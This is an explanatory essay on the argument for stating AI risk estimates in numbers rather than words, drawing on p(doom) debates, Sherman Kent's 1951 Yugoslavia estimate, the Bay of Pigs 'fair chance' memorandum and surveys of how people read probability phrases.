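# Misreading of Verbal Probability Phrases as an Argument for Numerical AI Risk Estimates

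## What is the argument for stating AI risk in numbers instead of words?

A probability phrase, such as "likely", "a fair chance" or "a serious possibility", expresses how probable something is without using a number. People use these phrases when they discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters want estimates of AI risk to include numbers because different readers take the same phrase to mean very different probabilities. If an expert calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely", two readers may come away with quite different ideas of the danger. Critics reply that nobody knows enough about such a catastrophe to put a number on its probability, and that a percentage makes a guess seem more reliable than it is.

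For years this was mostly an argument among specialists, but in September 2026 the numbers reached a mass audience. As the news site Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Such a figure is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to a companion piece, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also vary widely. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy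 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, instead said "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which helps only a listener who already has a figure for nuclear war.

### What a probability means when the event can happen only once

A numerical estimate is a probability given as a number or a range, such as 5% or 1 to 10%. Its meaning is clear enough when the event can happen many times. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) uses the example of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, which anyone can check by drawing a hundred balls and counting the white ones.

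A person who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% is giving a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief. The figure can't come from counting how often such catastrophes occur, because the event may happen only once or never. Roughly, this person is as sure of a catastrophe as they would be of drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten, and ought to regard a bet on it at nine to one as fair, assuming the winnings could be collected.

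Confidence differs from probability in that it concerns how good the evidence behind an estimate is. Alexander asks for the probability of heads from a fair coin, from a coin that is probably biased in an unknown direction, and from an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without explaining how. The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. Alexander sees no harm in this, since anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask.

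In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees harm in stating AI risk as a single percentage. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The observer might put the probability of a star at 1/3, based on the sides seen. But 1/6 and 4/6 are also sensible answers to slightly different questions, because the observer has firm evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, while a star remains possible on four. Lohn argues that with AI, ignorance matters far more than randomness, and that a single percentage conflates these questions. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn suspects that loose terminology causes some of the disagreement about AI and offers additional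 numbers as the remedy, so the argument does not support using phrases like "significant risk" instead.

### The premises

The argument for numbers has several parts, which its supporters tend to run together. In order, they are:

1. Readers take the same probability phrase to mean different probabilities.
2. The differences are large enough to change decisions.
3. Defined scales do not cure this. (A defined scale is an official table that assigns a range of probabilities to each of a few phrases.)
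4. Coarse phrases also discard information.
5. Statements about AI risk rely on such phrases.

Conclusion: estimates of AI risk should carry numbers.

Supporters usually introduce premise 1 with two episodes from American government. The chapter *Words of estimative probability* retells the first, a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Friedman and colleagues describe the second, a memorandum that gave the Bay of Pigs invasion "a fair chance". There is also survey evidence from Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, who asked 1,700 people what "likely" meant and found that 90% of the answers fell between 55% and 90%. The premise would fail if such differences came mostly from the artificial setting of a survey and shrank when people read the phrase in context in a real document.

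Premise 2 requires that the differences in how readers interpret a phrase matter to someone making a decision. Some don't, since a picnic would go ahead whether the chance of rain was 10% or 15%. But Alexander points out that many people and space agencies would act differently on a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than on a 25% chance, and "unlikely" can describe both.

Premise 3 rules out an alternative to numbers, which is to define the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as 66 to 100%, and at least one writer has proposed that AI safety researchers borrow the panel's table. If readers learned such a table and followed it, the argument from misreading would lose most of its force.

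The loss of information in premise 4 would occur even if no one misread the words. If every reader agreed on what "unlikely" covers, a forecaster who believed 5% and another who believed 25% would still send the same message by using it. Four phrases give a speaker four options, as Alexander notes, while whole percentages give about a hundred. Whether this loss matters depends on the forecaster, since someone who cannot tell a 20% event from a 25% one loses nothing by using one word for both.

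Premise 5 is about how people write and talk. It could be true of company documents and speeches but not of researchers, many of whom, like Hubinger, already give percentages.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that readers misunderstand numbers less than they misunderstand words. Axios gives a reason to question this. Inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

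### Hickman's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, then a technical product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave one of the fullest statements of this argument about AI in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (August 2024). She was answering *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published a month earlier on their site AI as Normal Technology. They argued that governments should not rely on forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI, because forecasters have no comparable past events, dependable theory or relevant track record to justify them.

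Hickman starts by observing that everyone, including people who object to forecasts, makes claims about the future. He objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the word "negligible" for the risk, because different people will understand it very differently. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", which does not commit them to saying that it is. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and that good policies are compatible with a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what the range is, and these questions are harder to dismiss than his objection to "negligible".

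To show what numbers add, Hickman imagines one person who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both say they would worry more if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand and the second's only to 10.2%. The first estimate rises by a much larger factor because that person had given the attack a 1% chance, while the second had given it 80% and so learned little from it. If both had said only that they were now more worried, a listener could not have told where they disagreed.

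The example needs a small repair. Before the event, a person's probability of catastrophe has to equal a weighted average of what they would believe with the attack and without it:

P(catastrophe) = P(attack) × P(catastrophe given attack) + P(no attack) × P(catastrophe given no attack)

The first person's figures are inconsistent. They give the attack a 1% chance and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it happened, which alone contributes one in 100,000 to their initial estimate, ten times the one in a million they stated. With a 1% chance of an attack, their estimate could rise to one in 10,000 at most. Hickman also calls the jump a tenfold update when it is thousandfold. A tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent with the other figures. The second person's figures are consistent, and their estimate would fall to about 9.2% if no attack came. Correcting the error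 doesn't change the lesson about the two updates, and readers can catch the error only because Hickman wrote the example in numbers.

Hickman takes a real example from the months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 15 December 2021, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine". On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February, Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Hickman doubts that anyone could have combined these statements into one picture. Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, then rose overnight to 70% on 11 February.

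The comparison is a little uneven because the phrases came from three different speakers, while the percentages came from one running forecast on one fixed question. A single official who moved from "unlikely" to "quite likely" would also have shown a rise. Still, the magazine's "probably won't" and the president's "distinct possibility" may not have conflicted, although they appear to, because a probability of 34% fits both.

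Hickman adds that numerical forecasts can make people accountable. Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction, but people who put probabilities on the pace of AI progress build up a track record. Hickman suggests that people who are repeatedly surprised by that progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype.

### Other versions of the argument

The philosopher Toby Ord had made much of this argument four years earlier in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future. Ord writes that some readers take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in 50, which means much of the work that went into an estimate never reaches them. He also objects that the phrase suggests the risk is small enough to ignore, when even a small probability of catastrophe matters a great deal. People also need numbers to compare one risk with another.

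*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) cites Ord on the drawbacks of vagueness and gives numerical estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, splits the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Their product was about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to over 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith uses numbers because they communicate a best guess better than "purely qualitative terms" such as "significant risk", and because they make disagreement more productive. A critic can say which of the six probabilities looks wrong and by how much.

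Words would work badly in an argument like Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps. If he had called each step "likely", a reader who took that to mean 55%, the low end of the Mauboussins' range, would get about 3% for all six, while a reader who took it to mean 90% would get about 53%.

More recent calls for numbers rest on somewhat different grounds. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews five AI developers' public safety frameworks. MIRI invites any lab that thinks the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low "to quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them". The aim is to open the labs' judgments to criticism, and preventing misreading is a secondary concern at most. MIRI states its own view in words, saying that if anyone creates superintelligence at the field's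 present level of understanding, "the most likely outcome is disaster". That wording fits a probability of 95%, but also one of 40% if every alternative is less likely.

A convening described in a report by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) also supported quantitative tiers of AI risk, on the grounds that quantitative modelling is best practice in nuclear safety and aviation and shows how much a safeguard reduces expected harm. The report recommends systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative modelling fails, a concession absent from Hickman's post. Researchers continue to collect numerical estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters gave probabilities in May and June 2026 for events that included a major government restricting the release of an AI model. Many questions specified a pace of AI progress so that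 the institute could partly separate out the risk that faster progress adds.

### Conveying a judgment and being right

A number can convey a judgment better than a phrase does, but that doesn't make the judgment accurate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the risk at 10 to 20%. He has also said, as Axios reports, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess and giving a "gut feeling". The two statements are consistent. A listener who hears "10 to 20%" knows what Hinton's gut feeling is, which they would not have learned from "a real danger", but still doesn't know whether it is correct.

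Carlsmith similarly asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and says the six claims are too loosely worded to count as forecasts of the kind that people trade on prediction markets. Alexander makes both claims about questions such as elections and impeachments, where good forecasters have records that anyone can check. On AI, Alexander relies more on the first claim, conceding that people hold these probabilities more lightly than most but maintaining that a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

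Narayanan and Kapoor's objection mainly concerns the accuracy of the estimates. Someone could accept all five premises and still agree with them that no government should restrict AI based on a guess, however clearly stated. But they also dispute the claim about communication, arguing that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways. Experimenters can test this, just as they have tested how people interpret probability words.

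## What went wrong in the Yugoslavia estimate and the Bay of Pigs memorandum?

Yugoslavia was a communist state that had broken with the Soviet Union in 1948, and by early 1951 American officials feared that Soviet allies in Eastern Europe would invade it. That March, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast, National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 29-51, on the probability of an invasion that year. Sherman Kent sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the text. He described how the estimate was worded in *Words of estimative probability*, a confidential 1964 article for other intelligence staff.

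The analysts admitted that they did not know Soviet intentions. Their main conclusion, which survives in full in the CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from later in 1951, gives three possibilities. Soviet leaders might expect their allies to win without Western intervention, they might expect the West to give Yugoslavia enough help to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, or they might be ready for a general war and attack regardless. The analysts couldn't tell which was right, but they judged from the military and propaganda preparations that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A draft of the estimate, the CIA's *NIE-29*, had said that the possibility "cannot be overlooked" and that recent signs neither proved nor disproved an intention to attack. The final wording sounds stronger, but nobody could say how much stronger.

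A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean something much lower, though Kent does not give their figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds they had meant when they approved the sentence. Their answers ranged from about a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance.

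The board's answers disturbed Kent more than the State Department's mistake. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, the board had presided over it, and a committee of the intelligence agencies had approved it, yet its authors had misunderstood one another. It was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months appearing to agree on judgments when it had not. The State Department could hardly have read the phrase correctly, because its authors had not agreed on a meaning. A reader who took it to mean 20% would have agreed with one author and differed from another by 60 percentage points.

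Kent asked about the odds of an invasion, so the range of answers reflects disagreement over what the Soviet Union would do as well as over what "serious possibility" meant. A member who thought an attack improbable and one who expected it could both approve the sentence without having to argue. Separating the two kinds of disagreement would require asking people about the phrase itself, as a CIA survey published alongside Kent's article did. Kent was also recalling informal conversations from thirteen years earlier, and he names no decision that went wrong because of the misunderstanding. The fact that no invasion came in 1951 doesn't show whose odds were best, since an event with an 80% probability fails to happen one time in five.

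On 4 May the agencies issued an update, NIE 29/1, which reported that the Soviet allies had become better able to attack with little or no warning. They decided that this gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion without changing it, and they wrote "serious possibility" again. Kent, by his own account, had known for weeks how little the phrase conveyed. An official comparing the two documents could not have told whether the agencies now thought an attack more probable, or by how much.

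### Kent's table and the rule for "possible"

Kent blamed the misunderstanding partly on the word "possibility". Anything that is neither certain nor impossible is possible, but there is enough evidence to estimate odds for only some of these things. In a race with ten horses, Kent wrote, any of them could win, "even the one with three legs", though the odds against that one are overwhelming. Intelligence officers often have much less evidence than that. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, so that the word would alert readers to make contingency plans.

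This led to a rule that "possible" must never take a modifier. "Serious possibility" broke the rule because it suggested odds without stating them. Kent admitted that in ordinary speech people also use "possible" to mean a low probability, below 20, 30 or 40%. A reader who didn't know the rule might still take "possible" on its own as an estimate.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a chart for events whose odds they could estimate. They began by attaching odds to 11 phrases, but saw that the intelligence was too inexact to justify such fine distinctions, and that even where analysts could justify them, readers would not get them from the words. They tried again with five grades, this time starting from the numbers. The last column below shows the range calculated from each of Kent's margins.

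| Phrase | Probability | Margin, in percentage points | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 | 2–12% |

If the board had used this table for Yugoslavia, Kent would have wanted "probable" and the member at 20% would have wanted "probably not". They would have had to argue about it before publishing. But the table has gaps. A danger with a 15% probability is too likely for "almost certainly not" and not likely enough for "probably not".

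Kent also departs from his own figures, even though he was campaigning for consistent usage. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% in his table, but in a note to readers he puts "unlikely" at about one in four. In the same note, "almost certain" not to happen means a chance of 5% or less, compared with 7% in the table. These slips are small, since 25% and 5% both fall within the table's margins, and one in four makes some sense because it mirrors the 75% for "probable".

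Kent raises a harder problem in a footnote. Analysts who see a 30% chance of something important and follow the table should call it "improbable" or "unlikely", but Kent thought readers would take this much more negatively than the analysts intended. The problem comes from directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or to its not happening. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a 30% chance" presents it as something that might. Kent notes only that there are ways around the problem and that they take more words, though he avoids it in the footnote by writing "a 30-percent chance".

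Some of Kent's colleagues opposed the whole project. He called them "poets", a term he admitted was mildly disapproving, and called his own side "mathematicians". Kent wrote that the poets believed a writer on world affairs can convey only a general sense of things. They wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases where the evidence would not support even "probably". One of them told Kent that artificial definitions give language a "bogus precision".

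Kent replied that "may well" lets a writer suggest odds while avoiding responsibility for any. This objection holds against a writer who has odds in mind and won't state them, but less well against one who has only a vague sense that something is more than barely possible. Kent's rule would make that writer put down plain "possible", which leaves out even that vague sense. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and that a carefully chosen word may be lost on them.

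The chart never went into the estimates. A few people pinned copies to their office walls, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, although official scales came later. New synonyms kept appearing, and no drafter could tell the director of central intelligence that his revision broke the rules. Other specialists also defined the terms differently from Kent. Interpreters of aerial photographs, for example, used "possible" roughly where he would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain".

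Kent asked analysts to think in terms of odds and then choose one of five phrases, which makes him an early advocate of a defined scale. He did not ask them to put numbers in their estimates, though people who want numerical estimates often cite him. He had also seen how numbers could mislead. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The staff feared that the tables would become separated from the written warnings, so they overprinted the tables in red with a notice against using them without the cautionary text.

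### The "fair chance" memorandum

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he inherited a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro's government. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to review it. On 3 February they sent their evaluation to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

The Chiefs judged the plan's initial military prospects favourable but listed serious weaknesses. They knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. The supply arrangements would be inadequate against "moderate, determined resistance". Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcement, the Cuban army could eventually wipe out the beachhead. They still concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" and could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow even if it fell short.

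The Chiefs also left unclear what they meant by success. In the attached study, the exiles had three tasks: to land, to hold a beachhead long enough to establish a provisional government and set off uprisings, and to join guerrilla bands if Castro's forces drove them out. The Chiefs thought the force should be able to manage the landing and the guerrilla fighting, and gave the beachhead and its political aims "a fair chance of success". Their conclusions also gave "a fair chance" to "ultimate success", but they did not define it, and setting up a provisional government on a beach is much easier than overthrowing Castro. If the Chiefs had written "30%" instead, readers would still have had to guess which outcome it referred to.

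The figure of 30% comes from later accounts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) says that the Chiefs had agreed among themselves on a probability of about 30%, and cites Peter Wyden's *Bay of Pigs: The Untold Story*, published in 1979, 18 years after the invasion. Some retellings give 25%, or odds of three to one against. The Chiefs put no percentage in the memorandum, so it cannot show which figure is right. The difference hardly matters to the argument, because both figures are well below even odds.

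Bates and Rosenbloom (1998) give no percentage in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case that draws on the same pages of Wyden. They write that a committee under Brigadier General David Gray gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation, and that the Chiefs then toned down its doubts. The Chiefs saw the operation as the CIA's business and thought it impertinent to offer opinions that nobody had requested. If this is right, they chose their wording partly out of tact, and they might have softened a number too.

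Gray later explained that his group expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Friedman and colleagues quote Wyden as writing that in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. These recollections are good evidence of Gray's regret but weaker evidence of what he meant in 1961, because he was looking back on a disaster in which his committee had played a part.

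There is less evidence of how Kennedy read "a fair chance" than of how the State Department read the Yugoslavia estimate, because Kent gave the department his odds and saw the reaction himself. Friedman and colleagues write that Kennedy took the phrase to mean favourable odds and later resented his advisers for not expressing their doubts more clearly. Bates and Rosenbloom put more weight on what the Chiefs left out. The new administration did not know that the Chiefs were holding back, so their lack of criticism looked like an endorsement. Neither account quotes Kennedy on what he thought the phrase meant. Friedman does write in *War and Chance* that senior officials repeatedly referred to the Chiefs' judgment over the following weeks as they debated whether to go ahead.

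By then they were no longer debating the plan that the Chiefs had judged, which was for a landing near Trinidad, a port on Cuba's south coast. On 11 March Kennedy asked for a plan in which American involvement would be less obvious. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the CIA responded within days by proposing a landing at the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs called the new plan feasible but thought Trinidad offered better prospects. They had said success would depend on support from local people, and they warned that this support might be limited because the Bay of Pigs was hard to reach. Bates and Rosenbloom write that senior civilian officials seem to have overlooked the Chiefs' preference for Trinidad. So neither "a fair chance" nor the 30% behind it described the invasion that took place, and Kennedy would have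 needed a new estimate for the new plan.

### What else shaped Kennedy's decision

Kennedy was under pressure to act quickly. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned him that if he cancelled the operation, the exiles would return to the United States and talk about it. Guatemala's president wanted the exiles out of their training camp in his country by the end of April. The CIA also expected Castro to receive Soviet-built jets soon, after which a small landing would be hopeless. Dulles told Kennedy that the operation's prospects were even better than those of the 1954 coup the agency had backed in Guatemala.

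On 13 April, ten weeks after the "fair chance" memorandum and four days before the landing, Kennedy received a report from Jack Hawkins, a Marine colonel helping to prepare the force. Hawkins stated unambiguously that he had become more confident that the exiles could both win their first battles and overthrow Castro. According to the State Department summary, this message largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts. Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, later called it the most instrumental paper in convincing the president.

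Kennedy also thought that failure would do little harm, because the exiles could retreat to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. That was plausible at Trinidad, but the mountains were about 80 miles from the Bay of Pigs. Accounts conflict over whether anyone told him. According to the State Department's account, he asked about it on 29 March, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official behind the plan, replied that the force would have to withdraw. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed out the problem, and that in April Kennedy was still counting on the men to "melt into the mountains".

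Gleijeses (1995), in *Ships in the Night*, concludes that the invasion went ahead because the CIA and the White House wrongly assumed they were speaking the same language. As Warner (1998) summarises the argument in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair*, the White House believed that the exiles could escape and become guerrillas. CIA officials said they believed this too, but tacitly expected Kennedy to send in American troops rather than let the force be defeated. Unlike the misunderstanding Kent complained about, this one concerned what would happen if the plan failed, so a percentage for the plan's success would not have exposed it.

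Officers who inspected the exiles' training in late February put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that without surprise the effort would fail. Together, these judgments imply at most a 15% chance of success, half the figure the retellings attribute to the Chiefs. Bates and Rosenbloom write that the Chiefs apparently did not consider this a serious danger, and that the Chiefs' next report to Kennedy was again hedged but fairly optimistic.

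Bissell was much more hopeful. In February he wrote that the force had "a good chance of overthrowing" Castro, according to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces. About a week before the landing he told Robert Kennedy that the chances of success were roughly two in three. Kennedy could tell from this estimate what Bissell believed, but the belief was poorly founded. The CIA's inspector general later found, as Warner recounts, that the agency had failed to assess the chances realistically.

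If the Chiefs had written "30%", Kennedy could have compared it with Bissell's two in three and asked why the military was so much more pessimistic than the CIA. "A fair chance" gave him no reason to ask, and this is probably the best argument that a number would have helped. But it is conjecture that a number would have changed his decision. He might have trusted the CIA anyway, since it was running the operation and Dulles could point to its success in Guatemala, or he might have accepted a 30% chance of removing Castro because he expected failure to do little harm.

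## How differently do people read the same phrase?

Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people to put numbers on probability phrases in isolation, whereas Kent's colleagues were also judging what the Soviet Union would do. People agreed fairly well on some common phrases, including "likely", and very poorly on others, including the one in Kent's story.

### The early surveys

In 1964, the CIA published one of the first surveys, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, alongside Kent's article. It covered 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10, or marked it "not applicable". The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most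 common one.

Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. "Almost certainly" did best, with 99% of analysts within 10 points of 90%. For "likely", 83% were within 10 points of 70%, and for "unlikely", 80% were within 10 points of 20%. The failures included "might", "could", "believe" and "possibly".

"Serious possibility" also failed. The analysts' answers had two peaks, but Wark recorded a single figure of 60%, and only 49% of analysts came within 10 points of it. Wark gives a significant range of 25 to 95%. So Kent's board members could have differed as much as they did even if they had all expected the same thing of the Soviet Union.

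Policy officers generally read phrases as weaker than analysts did. For example, their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%. But they read "serious possibility" as slightly stronger than the analysts did, most often choosing 70%. In Kent's story, the State Department took that phrase to mean much less than his 65%, so its reading may not have been typical of policy readers.

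Wark's test for consensus was generous. "Likely" passed even though about one analyst in six put it outside 60 to 80%. The method also hid some uncertainty, because Wark averaged the answers of anyone who marked several adjacent figures. Someone who thought "possible" could mean anything from 10 to 90% was recorded as answering 50%, the same as someone who thought it meant even odds.

Wark put some of the phrases into 17 sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed, to check whether testing them in isolation had given misleading results. For the expressions he compared, the most common answer moved by no more than 10 points. The share of analysts near the most common answer rose from 53% to 56% for "possible" and from 55% to 76% for "believe", which appeared in a sentence saying that something would not happen. Wark thought the check was inconclusive because each phrase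 had only one sentence and respondents might have drawn on what they knew of the subject. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people stop disagreeing about a phrase once they see it in a document.

Only one of the 303 people who replied refused to put a number on any expression. Wark suspected that many who disapproved of the exercise had not returned the form, so the survey probably missed some of the colleagues whom Kent called poets.

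Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people what probabilities they associated with 41 phrases and found their answers reasonably consistent. But the probabilities for opposite phrases didn't always add up to 100%. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than the 21% that symmetry would give. A reader who knows what probability a colleague means by "likely" therefore can't subtract it from 100% to work out what the colleague means by "unlikely".

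The best-known illustration of the problem comes from a much smaller study. Scott Barclay and colleagues, working for the US Defense Department, gave 23 NATO officers sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the probability phrase. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, later published the officers' answers in a book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. Barclay noted that the officers knew Kent's table but did not follow it. In a sample this small, one unusual answer can make a phrase look far more ambiguous than it is.

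### Differences between people and within one person

The commonest measure of spread in these surveys is the standard deviation. If *n* people give answers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with mean *m*, it is

SD = √[ ((*x*₁ − *m*)² + (*x*₂ − *m*)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *m*)²) / *n* ]

Squaring the distances gives extreme answers a lot of weight, so a few people who misread the question can raise the figure considerably. The interquartile range avoids this because it is the width of only the middle half of the answers. A wider version covers the middle 80%.

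These measures treat each person's reading as a single number, but someone may think "likely" fits 70% perfectly, 60% fairly well and 95% badly. A membership function records how well a phrase fits each probability for one person. The researcher asks the person to rate the fit from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly) and plots the ratings as a curve. The peak is the probability that the phrase fits best, and the width indicates how vague the phrase is to that person. Two people can have the same peak but different widths, and a survey that collects only one number per person would not show this difference.

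A large spread can also arise in two ways. People may have stable but different meanings for a phrase, or each person may give different answers on different days. If these sources are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

total variance = variance between people + variance within a person

Suppose different people's answers for "likely" have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one person's repeated answers would have a standard deviation of 5. The stable differences between people then have a standard deviation of √(100 − 25), or about 8.7 points. If each person's repeated answers had a standard deviation of 10, individual inconsistency would explain the whole spread, and there would be no stable differences between people.

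An editor who learns that one analyst's "likely" means 60% and another's means 80% can correct for the difference, but not for an analyst whose meaning changes every week. Few early studies asked people the same thing more than once. Ruth Beyth-Marom's 1982 study of forecasters was one that made it possible to separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) reviewed it and two other studies, and concluded that individuals assign numbers to phrases fairly consistently but differ a great deal from one another.

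Some of these differences come from people having different vocabularies. Dhami and Wallsten compared the phrases that participants used for probabilities and found that they varied enormously from person to person. But when they ranked each person's phrases from weakest to strongest, one person's third-strongest phrase, for example, meant about the same as another's, even if the words were different. Someone who knew all of a writer's phrases could use their ranking to translate them, but the reader of a report usually sees only one or two.

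### Kucharski's quiz

*CAPphrase* describes an online quiz that the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski used to collect a much larger sample, of more than 5,000 people. Each person first saw ten pairs of phrases and chose which phrase in each pair conveyed a higher probability. They then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order. Kucharski released the resulting data, about 150,000 judgments, in early 2026.

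Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated results for all 5,174 people in the released data, and the table below gives a selection. The fourth column divides the top of the middle 80% of answers by the bottom, to show how many times larger one reader's probability can be than another's.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Top divided by bottom | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
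| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 10 | 6.0 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 20 | 12.4 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 6 | 11.3 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 4 | 17.7 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 1 | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 3.2 | 20.5 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 1.1 | 5.8 |

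"Realistic possibility" has the widest spread of all 19 phrases: the middle 80% of answers span 55 percentage points. The middle half span 35 points, according to *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of the same data by the AI model Claude Fable 5 that shows its code. Most people took the phrase to mean around 60%, but a quarter put it below 40%. One explanation is that some people hear "realistic" as encouragement, while others hear "possibility" as a caution. The phrase is common in British intelligence reports, where it officially means 40 to 50%.

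"Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" are almost as bad. Each has a median of 40% and a standard deviation of 17 or 18 points. Wark's analysts had also failed to agree on "could", "might" and "possibly", although "may" narrowly passed. People have long disagreed about "possible" by itself, too. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that they found broad agreement on most of them, with the notable exception of "possible", which some people put near zero and others near 50%.

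"Serious possibility" belongs to an unusually ambiguous family of phrases. The standard deviation for "realistic possibility" is about twice the one for "likely". Thimons overstates this ratio as nearly three. If the answers followed a bell curve, two people chosen at random would differ by around 12 points on "likely" and 23 on "realistic possibility". A 12-point difference is enough to matter in some decisions, but it is much smaller than the 60 points that separated Kent's colleagues.

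The typical reading has also changed little. Wark's analysts most often gave 70% for "likely" in the 1960s, and Kucharski's median is 75%. Both figures are 20% for "unlikely". Neither survey included "a fair chance", the phrase in the Bay of Pigs memorandum, so neither shows whether Kennedy's reading of it would have been unusual.

### Small probabilities

Standard deviation understates how much people disagree about phrases for small probabilities. The middle 80% of answers for "highly unlikely" covers 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for "likely", but it runs from 1% to 20%. Someone who spent money on preventing a disaster in proportion to its probability would spend twenty times as much at 20% as at 1%. Between the bottom and top of the range for "likely", their spending would rise by less than half.

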